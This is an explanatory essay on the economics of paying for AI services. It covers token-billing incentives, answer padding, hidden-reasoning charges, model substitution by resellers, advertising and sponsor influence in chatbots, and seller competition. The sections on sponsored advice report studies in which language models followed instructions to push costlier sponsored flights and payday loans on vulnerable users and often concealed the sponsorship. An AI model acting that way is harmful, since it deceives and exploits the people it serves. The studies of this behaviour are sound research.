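Charging by the character instead of the token could remove a provider's incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens. If "Damascus" costs more as four tokens than as two, a provider whose model produced two gains by reporting four. To prevent this, every way of dividing the word must cost the same, including the division into eight single letters. If the price of a text is also the sum of the prices of its tokens, then "Damascus" must cost the same as its eight letters combined. Velasco and colleagues prove the general result that, among prices that add up token by token, only those that charge for characters are incentive-compatible, meaning that honest reporting is also the most profitable.

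The simplest such price is the same for every character. A provider can set it by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character in its past answers. If that average is 0.25, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. "Damascus" then costs $0.00002 however the provider splits it into tokens, and anyone can check the charge by counting characters.

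The provider bears more risk under this arrangement, because its costs still depend on the number of tokens. In the researchers' tests with the same Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable, depending on the provider's original margin. The answers that lost money had unusually few characters per token, as answers to prompts in languages other than English often do. A uniform price could therefore give providers a reason to neglect some languages. The researchers' theorem allows different prices for different characters, though, so a provider could charge more for a Chinese character than for a Latin letter. Charging per character also gives providers a reason to develop more efficient ways of dividing text into tokens, since they keep the savings.

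The theorem does not cover prices that do not depend on the length of the text. A flat monthly fee also gives a provider no reason to misreport tokens, but it gives the provider a reason to do less work.

### Longer answers

Charging by the character does not stop a provider from making its answers longer. If the model writes 600 words where 200 would do, the count is accurate and the customer received the text. This is overtreatment, and customers may find it harder to object to than overcharging, because some of them want a thorough answer.

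Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested how much a provider could lengthen a model's answers. In experiments with four open models, they made answers to multiple-choice questions more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average. A customer who checked only whether the answers were right would have noticed little. But the most extreme versions read unnaturally, so a provider that wanted to avoid complaints would have to lengthen answers less.

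Length alone is poor evidence of padding, since nobody knows how long the answer should have been. Chen and colleagues therefore ask a service the same question twice, adding a request for more detail the second time. An ordinary model then writes much more, while one that already pads its answers can add less. Using 20 questions, this test caught an average of 85% of padding services in their experiments and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest ones.

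When the researchers applied the test to 15 real services, it flagged seven. The test detects a pattern in a service's answers but does not show why the service produces it. It is meant to catch any undisclosed step by the provider that lengthens answers, even one the provider believes improves them. A model that its developer trained to be exhaustive might also have little room to write more, and the four models in the experiments cannot represent all such cases.

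### Hidden reasoning

Customers can see the long answers they pay for, but reasoning models also generate a chain of thought before answering, and providers often charge for this text without showing it. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI bills for all of the reasoning its o1 and o3 models generate but returns only a short summary. Google's Gemini 2.5 models also return summaries, and Anthropic's extended thinking shows the reasoning only in part.

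Providers have legitimate reasons to hide a model's full reasoning. Competitors could use it to train similar models, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it may contain private information. Charging for unseen work is also common elsewhere. Lawyers, for example, bill clients for hours of reading that the clients never see, and this is not overcharging if the hours are real.

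But a customer can hardly check the count. Suppose she is billed for 3,000 tokens and sees an answer of 300, so 2,700 are hidden. If the provider overstated the hidden tokens by 20%, the bill would rise to 3,540 tokens, or 18% more, and she could not tell from the answer. Comparing bills would not reliably reveal the overcharge either, because a model may reason at length about one question and briefly about the next. A price per character would not help, because she cannot count the hidden characters.

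Even if the provider counts tokens accurately, the model may have used more reasoning than it needed. A provider paid by the token earns more when its model repeats the same reasoning five times than when it stops at the answer. The customer cannot tell whether the problem was hard or the model was wasteful, and the provider has little reason to help her find out.

Researchers have proposed ways to audit hidden token counts, but Hoque and colleagues found that all three methods they examined can fail when the provider controls the evidence. In the worst case, a dishonest provider could have charged about $1,569 for $100 worth of reasoning without being detected. One of the three, the method that had needed fewer than 70 answers to catch a dishonest provider, could miss substantial overcharging even when the customer could read all the reasoning.

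An auditor who cannot see the model at work has to trust some of the provider's own records. Checking those records against each other only shows whether they are consistent, and a careful provider can make false records consistent. Hoque and colleagues conclude that an audit needs evidence from outside the provider's control. For example, a third party could run the same request again, or secure hardware could certify what the model did. Their results concern what a dishonest provider could do and do not accuse any company of doing it.

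### Which model answered?

Customers also choose and pay for a particular model. In model substitution, the provider serves a different one, usually cheaper. It might use a smaller model from the same family, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. If the provider still charges the full price, it is overcharging. If the cheaper model is too weak for the job, the customer is also undertreated.

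A provider may substitute one model for another without intending fraud. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may send requests to another version of a model when the promised one is busy. The customer still doesn't get what she ordered, and a researcher who publishes results under the promised model's name will unknowingly mislead her readers.

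Cai and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test. For each prompt x, the promised model gives the answer y with probability P_spec(y|x), and the service gives it with probability P_actual(y|x). If the provider is honest, the two probabilities are equal for every prompt. The customer sees only individual answers, not the probabilities, and because a model can answer the same question in many ways, one unexpected answer doesn't prove that the provider used a different model.

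The tests Cai and colleagues tried work best when the two models are very different. Earlier researchers had trained a program to recognise models by their writing style, and it was right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller models from one family. When Cai and colleagues used the same approach to tell models from their quantized copies, it did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is was also of little use, because the models often named their family and developer but gave their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time.

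Customers can use standard benchmarks to detect a much weaker substitute, but quantized copies score nearly as well as the originals. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a broad test of knowledge, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. On difficult science questions, the copy scored higher than the original, at 33% compared with 30%. Many customers probably lose little from such a substitution, although the quantized copy of a smaller Llama model did noticeably worse in mathematics, at 15% compared with 20%. Customers would presumably also want a share of the provider's savings.

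A provider that substitutes only some of the time is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues used a test that compares a large sample of answers from the service with a sample from the genuine model. When only a fifth of the answers came from a quantized copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest one.

When asked for a random digit, language models give some digits more often than others, and these digits vary by model. Suppose the promised model answers "7" 40% of the time and the substitute 20% of the time. If the substitute answers every request, a customer needs about 33 answers for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false accusation. If it answers only 30% of requests, the share of sevens falls from 40% to 34%, and she needs about 400 answers. As with the careless AI agent, halving the gap between the expected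 and actual shares roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, have since made partial substitution easier to detect. They too ask for random numbers and strings, but they look for answers that the promised model hardly ever gives. Suppose the substitute gives such an answer 10% of the time and the promised model never does. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer, the customer needs 29 answers if the substitute handles every request and 99 if it handles 30%. Halving the share of substituted requests now roughly doubles the number of answers needed, instead of quadrupling it. On commercial models that were sufficiently different from each other, their test detected substitution 85% of the time when 30% of requests were substituted, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases.

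So Cai and colleagues' pessimism about text-only tests is partly out of date. But a test sensitive enough to detect small substitutions also detects innocent differences. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that offered the same model, they found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and differences in the software that runs the models. Cai and colleagues had the same problem when they compared two open models run on their own machines with commercial services. Even with randomness switched off, the answers never matched exactly across 100 questions. A customer who finds a difference has a reason to ask the provider about it, but she hasn't shown that the provider swapped the model.

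### What researchers found among resellers

Evidence of substitution in real sales comes mainly from unofficial resellers. Companies such as OpenAI do not sell access in some countries, including China and Russia, and their prices are high for many students and academics. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to well-known models through an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, without disclosing how they obtain that access. They call these services shadow APIs.

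The researchers started with code accompanying papers at two scientific conferences in 2024, then searched for other projects that used the same services. They identified 17 resellers, which had supplied models for 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular resellers in detail. They examined eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a customer can reach one named model). In their main method, fingerprinting, they sent each endpoint a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. The answers from 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) most resembled a model other than the one being sold. The answers from another three resembled the right model, but less closely than they should have.

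The researchers also tried the method on endpoints that they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. However, the mismatches were of several kinds, and some do not look like attempts to save money:

| Model that the answers resembled | Endpoints | Example |
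|---|---|---|
| A small model from another developer | 4 | GLM-4-9B, sold as GPT-5 |
| A model without the promised reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Chat, sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner |
| Another version of the promised model | 1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324, sold as DeepSeek-Chat |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-5, sold as GPT-5-mini |

Customers could tell little from the price about what they were getting. One reseller charged the official price for a "GPT-5" whose answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. It also charged about seven times the official price for a "Gemini 2.0 Flash" whose answers resembled those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another reseller charged 9% more than the official price for a "GPT-4o-mini" whose answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, also a small open model. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no relation between a reseller's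 price and the loss of accuracy. They conclude that paying more does not buy a more faithful service, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relation.

The fingerprints also fit poorly with some exam results. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 had fingerprints resembling that of GLM-4-9B, yet in a mathematics competition they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse. Perhaps the resellers sent only some of the requests to GLM-4-9B, or the fingerprint was wrong.

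By contrast, all three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they answered only about 37% of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have served the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. If so, a customer who checked only the model's identity would not have detected the change.

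The researchers call a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but say that the term does not establish intent. They did not contact the resellers because they feared this would change how the services behaved, so the resellers had no chance to explain. A reseller may itself have bought access from someone who swapped the model. The results cover only three of the 17 resellers, and the researchers do not extend them to the rest.

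*Gateways*, another kind of intermediary, are companies that give customers access to many developers' models through one interface. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) presents a tool for auditing their answers, speed and billing using only what an ordinary customer can see. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that this tool recorded undisclosed downgrades, changes of model and billing discrepancies at working gateways. Chen and colleagues cite billing discrepancies of up to 62.8% from audits of commercial gateways. Typical discrepancies may be far smaller, and billing errors can have causes other than dishonesty.

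### The major laboratories

These results do not show whether OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek misreport tokens or swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* judged resellers against the companies' official services, so it cannot show whether those services match their own descriptions.

Customers of these companies would also struggle to find out for themselves. The most sensitive software test that Cai and colleagues examined compares the probabilities that the service assigns to tokens with those of a genuine copy of the model. It can detect even quantization, although differences in hardware and software make the result less clear. In March 2025, OpenAI disclosed the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, and Anthropic disclosed none. But customers had no copy of either company's proprietary models for comparison. A customer could compare new answers with saved ones and notice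 that a model had changed, but she would not know whether it had been the promised model to begin with.

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most promising solution. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that can certify which program and model it is running without giving the customer the model itself. In their test on a small Llama model, it slowed text generation by 15% when the system handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works. The customer would have to trust the chipmaker and would need a reliable record of what the certified model is supposed to be. The provider would also have to agree to install the system.

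## Whom does an AI assistant serve when advertisers or sellers also pay?

Secure hardware could prove that a customer got the model she paid for, but it could not reveal whether somebody else had paid to influence the advice. A travel site may earn a commission when its assistant sells a particular airline's tickets, and a free chatbot may depend on advertisers for income. The company that runs the assistant then has a reason to please both its users and the advertisers or sellers, who may want different answers.

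### Two paymasters

Economists call this situation common agency. "Common Agency", a 1986 paper by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, is about several principals who each try to influence the same agent. An example shows why the customer tends to lose.

Suppose a customer asks a deployer's shopping assistant to choose between two products that cost the same. Product A is worth $10 more to her than product B, but the seller of B pays the deployer a $3 commission per sale. If she could rank the products herself, the commission would hardly matter, because she could offer the deployer $4 to order A and still come out $6 ahead.

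But she asked the assistant because she can't rank the products herself. If she offers $4 for finding the better one, the deployer can have the assistant recommend B as the better product and collect both payments, $7 in total. A fixed fee doesn't help either, because the deployer keeps it whichever product she buys. Although she has more at stake than the seller, she can't check whether she got what she paid for, whereas he can count his sales.

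Steering her to B may still cost the deployer something if she finds out. Suppose she does so with probability d and then takes away future business worth L dollars to the deployer. Steering pays if

3 > d × L.

If her future business is worth $40 and she has a 5% chance of finding out, the deployer expects to lose $2, so steering pays. With a 10% chance it expects to lose $4, and honest advice is more profitable. Her own loss of $10 affects the deployer's choice only if a larger loss is easier to notice or the deployer has to bear part of it. A deployer that always had to repay more than 30% of her loss would have no reason to steer her.

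Customers may also become suspicious. Suppose A suits half of all customers and B suits the other half. If an assistant always recommends B, following its advice is no better than choosing at random, and customers who knew this would have no reason to listen. Once enough customers ignored the assistant, the seller of B would stop paying for its recommendations. A deployer that wants to keep earning commissions therefore has a reason to steer only some customers, preferably those least able to notice.

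Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani studied commissions for advice in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), with financial and medical advice in mind. They found that commissions can steer customers towards products that are cheaper to supply, because a seller with low costs earns more on each sale and can afford a higher commission. This can be efficient when both products suit the customer about equally well, and capping commissions or requiring their disclosure can then do harm. In the example, however, B would have to cost at least $10 less to supply than A to make up for the customer's loss.

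### Models that are told to favour a sponsor

A deployer can bring a sponsor's interests into a conversation with one sentence in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the customer's message. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to such instructions when playing the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt asked but did not require the model to give priority to certain airlines, which the researchers picked at random for each trial. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one that cost about half as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer background.

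Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers whose jobs suggested they were well off and to 49% of those who seemed poor. A rich customer gains nothing by paying the extra cost, though she may mind it less.

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the assistant to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, on average they failed 65% of the time to disclose the sponsorship, which the customer needed to know about to judge the advice.

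The most worrying results concern payday loans, short-term loans that are very expensive. The system prompt told the model to promote certain payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, and a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of trials, so a model can refuse such an instruction.

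Wu and colleagues also modelled the choice between flights as a compromise between the customer's interest and the company's. A flight with price c costs a customer with wealth w an amount of utility c/w, so the same fare weighs more heavily on a poorer person. At a commission rate r, the company earns rc. If the two flights are otherwise equal, the probability that the model recommends the sponsored one is

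P = σ(α + β(c_n − c_s)/w + γ r c_s).

Here c_s is the price of the sponsored flight, c_n is the price of the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, while β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the customer's loss and the company's gain. With fares of $1,300 and $600 and a 10% commission, the customer pays $700 more so that the company can earn $130.

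The models mostly didn't push harder for a 20% commission than for 1%, though a human salesman presumably would. They responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. A replication by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), *Just Ask for a Table*, found the same pattern in GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by only a few percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it from 10–15% to about 90%.

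As noted earlier, a model does not work for pay. The commission gives the company a reason to write the instruction, and the model follows it to varying degrees. The experiments therefore show what could happen if a deployer asked a model to favour its sponsors, but not how many deployers do. They also tested only instructions in a prompt, although a company could instead train a model to favour sponsors.

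An honest deployer can't assume that a better instruction will stop a model from favoring sponsors. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most of them recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, frequently in over 90% of trials.

### What a customer can do by asking

Customers can give instructions too. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They then added each of four short requests to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

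| Request added by the customer | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

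The last request practically eliminated sponsored recommendations, but the table of flights may explain only part of that effect. The request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked nearly as well without a table. Once a customer asks for the cheapest flight, the assistant has little left to judge, and she could have found the answer herself by reading the prices.

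The requests therefore work for search qualities such as price. A customer choosing a pension or a surgeon usually can't reduce her wishes to a single number, and she may not know which facts to put in the table. The assistant in the experiment also had a complete list of flights, and a comparison table is less useful if it leaves out the sponsor's rivals.

The replication also raises doubts about the exact percentages. In both studies, a language model judged many of the replies. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies to three different judges, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. Estimates of concealed sponsorship varied even more, from 5% to 34%, so the original study's figure of 65% for concealment is also uncertain. However, with all three judges, the comparison request reduced sponsored recommendations to below 2% in the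 open-weight models.

One of the replication's main results is weaker than it looks. Maier and colleagues estimated α for GPT-3.5 at 0.81 and treated this as a close match to the original 0.86. But the original values all lie between 0 and 1 and appear to be probabilities, while 0.81 is a log-odds, equivalent to a probability of about 69%.

The replication's encouraging results did not extend to payday loans. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that a person in financial distress cannot shop around, so only safety training by the developer can protect her. They may be right, but they tested their four requests only on flights. A borrower who asked for a table showing the total cost of every way to borrow $500 might also get better advice.

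Their count of promotions was also crude, because it included any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply warned against such loans. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a rate that low.

### What shoppers see

The flight experiments used invented customers and instructions written by the researchers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited the assistants that shoppers use, with 117 requests for product advice that real people had typed into chatbots. The researchers submitted each request three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, to their programming interfaces, and to Google Search, which often includes an AI-written summary called an AI Overview in its results. They collected 1,536 responses.

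They then examined the 700 responses from the two websites and Google Search that named at least one product or brand. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of these responses, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT also called at least one product the best in 73% of responses, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

An expressed preference is not evidence that anyone paid for the recommendation. ChatGPT could give the least biased advice of the three and still word it most personally. The audit also used logged-out sessions, while OpenAI launched its advertising for logged-in users, so many of the responses may have had no connection with advertising. The wording could still matter if a bias existed, because a shopper given one confident pick has less reason to look at alternatives than one given a list.

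The responses also varied when the researchers repeated a request. For between 27% and 40% of requests, depending on the service, the assistant called a product the best in some responses but not in others. Given the same request, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of only 5.4% of the websites they displayed as sources. Two shoppers could therefore get different advice even if no seller had paid for it, which makes paid bias harder to recognise.

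### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, to logged-in adults in the United States. It later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in August it expanded advertising to 31 European markets, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free and Go plans, but not for subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, business and education customers, or people OpenAI identifies as under 18. Go costs $8 a month in the United States, so some paying customers see ads too. At launch, free users could opt out of ads by accepting fewer messages a day.

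OpenAI's central commitment in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* is that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company also says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, labels every ad as sponsored, and keeps ads visually separate from the answer. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has Ads for Free and Go Tier Users* (2026) gives further terms from the launch. By default, OpenAI chose ads using the topic of the conversation, past chats and past responses to ads. Advertisers received totals such as views or clicks, but not the conversations, and OpenAI promised to show no ads on sensitive topics such as health or politics.

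If OpenAI keeps its commitment, advertisers in ChatGPT pay for space near the advice, not for influence over it. That is much better for the customer than the $3 commission for recommending product B. The commitment has some force because it is public and specific, and US law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers about advertising.

But the company could keep its word and still have a reason to change its product in advertisers' favour. It earns more when users spend time on conversations that attract ads, and a rule about individual answers doesn't remove that incentive. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, dfewer calls the advertiser a second customer and predicts that developers will start to shape their users to suit advertisers instead of shaping the product to suit its users.

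The terms can also change. OpenAI reserved the right to introduce "additional formats, objectives and buying models" (Battelle, 2026, *First Look at OpenAI Ads*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called advertising "a last resort", according to The Week's *AI*.

Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Fortune, *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), although it already showed them in AI Overviews. In February, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads.

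An AI provider that sells no advertising may still pass on other companies' ads. AI agents often search and shop by calling outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible addresses for such tools and found evidence of advertising at 579 (0.57%). Only 9.3% of the ads collected carried an explicit sponsored label that an agent could pass on to its user, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Such ads are still rare, and the study did not measure whether they changed what agents told their users.

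### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can check who sees advertising and where it appears. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution in October, examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. In August, the same three researchers and a colleague published an audit that used 91 simulated accounts. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads and that most ads were for consumer goods.

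Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a working chatbot, which found that ChatGPT displayed them below its answers and separate from the text. This supports OpenAI's statement about where ads appear, but an advertiser could still influence an answer without any visible sign.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot tell whether OpenAI has subtly altered answers to favour a product, because they have no access to its training data or methods. This is true for a single user, but a researcher with many accounts could compare answers from before and after a company started to advertise, or from plans with and without ads.

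The comparison would need a lot of data. Suppose ChatGPT normally recommends a certain phone in 30% of answers and advertising raises this to 35%. A researcher would need about 1,400 answers with advertising and 1,400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. She would also have to rule out other causes, such as a good review published in the same week as the advertising campaign, or the use of different models on plans with and without ads. If commercial aims had affected the training of a model that both plans share, the answers on both would be biased in the same way, and the comparison would not detect the bias.

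Researchers can't avoid these difficulties by using the programming interface, which is cheaper and easier to control than the website. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same request to ChatGPT's website and programming interface at almost the same moment, the two shared only 12% of the source websites they displayed. Researchers may therefore learn little about what consumers see from an audit of the programming interface, even if it gives clean results.

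Access to the company's records would make the task much easier. *Advertising in AI systems*, a 2025 proposal, describes a design in which the system produces material for an answer without ads, fetches the sponsored text separately, and marks it before combining the two. An auditor who could see each stage could check whether the sponsored text had displaced anything useful. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which brings obligations on independent audits and researchers' access to data. It is not yet clear whether auditors will get records this detailed.

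### Paying for free access

The case for advertising is that someone has to cover the cost of serving users who don't pay. Shortly before ChatGPT introduced ads, roughly 95% of its nearly one billion weekly users were on the free plan, according to Sims in *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users*. OpenAI argues that ads fund better free and low-cost services, and a student who can't afford a subscription may reasonably prefer a good assistant with ads to a poor one without them.

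Advertising so far brings in little per user. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, which is only about $1 a year for each free user. Revenue per user is higher where ads appear, because many free users live in countries without them. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google's ads, but one advertiser had paid $1.72. A single account is weak evidence, but if the gap is typical, advertisers will eventually demand lower prices or ads that sell more. Demand for ads that sell more would make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

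Advertising also affects people who never see it. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a single platform that offers several plans and sets each plan's quality, amount of advertising and price. Customers differ in θ, the value they place on quality, which ranges from 0 to 1. The platform knows the distribution of θ but not any particular customer's θ, so it has to let customers choose their own plans.

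Without advertising, the platform has a reason to give some people nothing useful. A good cheap plan would bring in a little money from customers with a low θ, but it would also tempt customers with a high θ to switch down from the expensive plan. The platform therefore weighs each customer's value against this loss, using what economists call the virtual value,

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ),

where F(θ) is the share of customers with values below θ and f(θ) is the density at θ. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this equals 2θ − 1, which is negative for every customer below one half. A platform that relied on subscriptions alone would offer the lower half of its customers no useful service, even though they would have valued it. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve some of them.

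Other customers may pay for this improvement. Suppose a customer values the ad-free plan at $30 a month and a middle plan, which costs $8, at $12. The middle plan would leave her $4 better off, so the platform can charge her at most $26 for the ad-free plan. If ads reduce the middle plan's value to her to $10, the platform can raise the price of the ad-free plan to $28 without improving it. In the model of Ji and colleagues, introducing advertising benefits some users of fully ad-supported plans but harms users of partly ad-supported and ad-free plans.

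A moderate limit on advertising can therefore be better for customers overall than either a ban or no limit. It makes the cheaper plans more useful, which also holds down the price of the ad-free plan, but leaves enough advertising revenue to pay for the free service. The model does not show where the limit should be for ChatGPT, and it assumes a single seller, whereas ChatGPT has rivals.

More importantly, customers in the model know how good each plan is, including how much ads reduce its usefulness. That assumption is reasonable for a banner below an answer, which users can see and weigh against the price of avoiding it. It fails if a sponsor influences the advice itself, because customers who can't recognise worse advice have no reason to pay more for a plan without that influence, or to choose an assistant that works only for them.

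## Why does competition between sellers not remove the problem?

The usual argument for relying on competition is that customers don't have to supervise an AI service, because they can leave if they think it is cutting corners. Sellers that do poor work, pad their bills or steer users towards sponsors lose customers to sellers that don't. Since sellers know this, most of them will do decent work from the start, without customers having to understand the software or officials having to inspect it.

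Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets where buyers can judge quality only imperfectly, even after using the product. High-quality firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and more arrive by word of mouth. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* adds that a few discerning customers can be enough to keep a seller honest if the seller wants to keep their business.

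Competition between sellers can remove the problem only if customers are more likely to leave a bad seller than a good one. If they can't tell the two apart, they leave both equally often, and a seller loses no extra customers by doing bad work. The advertised price is the only thing they can nearly always compare. If customers prefer worse advice because it flatters them, the seller that supplies it gains customers.

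### A market with four sellers

Alexander Erlei and Lukas Meub analyse a small market of this kind in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, following earlier work by Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer. Four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller can tell which. A thorough service costs the seller 6 and solves either kind of problem, while a cheap service costs the seller 2 and solves only small ones. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and an unsolved one is worth nothing. A customer who stays out of the market earns 1.6. The sellers might, for example, offer AI tax assistants, where the thorough service is a long, careful run and the cheap one is a quick pass that is good enough for a simple return.

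Once a customer has chosen a seller, she must accept the service it picks and pay its price. With no rules, the seller earns 4 more from the cheap service than from the thorough one at any price, so it always provides the cheap one. Customers expect this. The cheap service solves half of all problems, so it is worth 5 to them on average, and they prefer to stay out of the market if the price is above 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, and the sellers undercut each other until the price reaches 3, because at 2 they would earn nothing. Each customer then earns 2 on average and each seller earns 1, for a total of 12.

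A seller can't win customers just by promising to be honest. Suppose one of the four sellers decides to give every customer the service she needs for a flat price of 5. Its costs would average 4, so it would earn 1 per customer, and each customer would gain 5 instead of 2. But the same seller could charge 5, provide everybody with the cheap service, and earn 3 per customer. Customers can't see which it will do, so they assume the worst, expect to gain nothing from the offer, and go to a rival that charges 3.

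More sellers would not solve this problem. If prices could take any value, a single seller would charge 3.4, and competition between many sellers would lower the price to 2. That would make each customer 1.4 better off. Every big problem would remain unsolved at either price, and total income would stay at 12, because the customers' gain would come entirely out of the sellers' profits.

Total income doubles if the market has a suitable rule. Under a verifiability rule, the customer can see which service the seller provided, so the seller can't bill her for the other one. Under a liability rule, the seller must solve the customer's problem.

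| Rule | Price | Service provided | Each customer earns | Each seller earns | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Always the cheap one | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 for cheap, 7 for thorough | The one she needs | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | 5 for either | The one she needs | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Verifiability works because it lets customers infer from a seller's prices what it will recommend. A seller that earned more on one service would always recommend that one. A seller that charges 3 for the cheap service and 7 for the thorough one earns 1 either way, so it has no reason to mislead customers. Customers expect to earn 5 from such a seller, compared with 3 from one that always sells the thorough service for 7 and 2 from one that always sells the cheap service for 3. They therefore choose the seller with equal margins, and competition now drives out the others.

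Under liability, sellers still overcharge by billing every customer for the thorough service, including those who got the cheap one. This does no harm here because competition holds the bill down to 5, only 1 more than the average cost.

The prediction generously assumes that sellers diagnose every problem correctly and at no cost, and that they choose honesty when dishonesty would earn them the same. Customers must also understand what a seller's margins imply about its conduct, which requires knowing its costs.

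Erlei and Meub show that meeting the same customers again doesn't make sellers behave better if everyone knows when the relationship will end, even though customers in this market learn whether their own problem was solved. Suppose the relationship lasts 16 rounds. In round 16 a seller has no future business to protect, so it cheats. Customers expect this however the seller behaves in round 15, so honesty in round 15 earns it nothing, and it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But most commercial relationships have no fixed end, which gives reputation a better chance of keeping sellers honest.

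### How much profit honesty needs

Suppose a seller earns a margin of m dollars a month from an honest service. It can save a further s dollars a month by cheating. If it cheats, customers find out with probability q each month, and the seller then loses all its business for good. A dollar next month is worth d dollars to the seller today, where d is a little less than 1.

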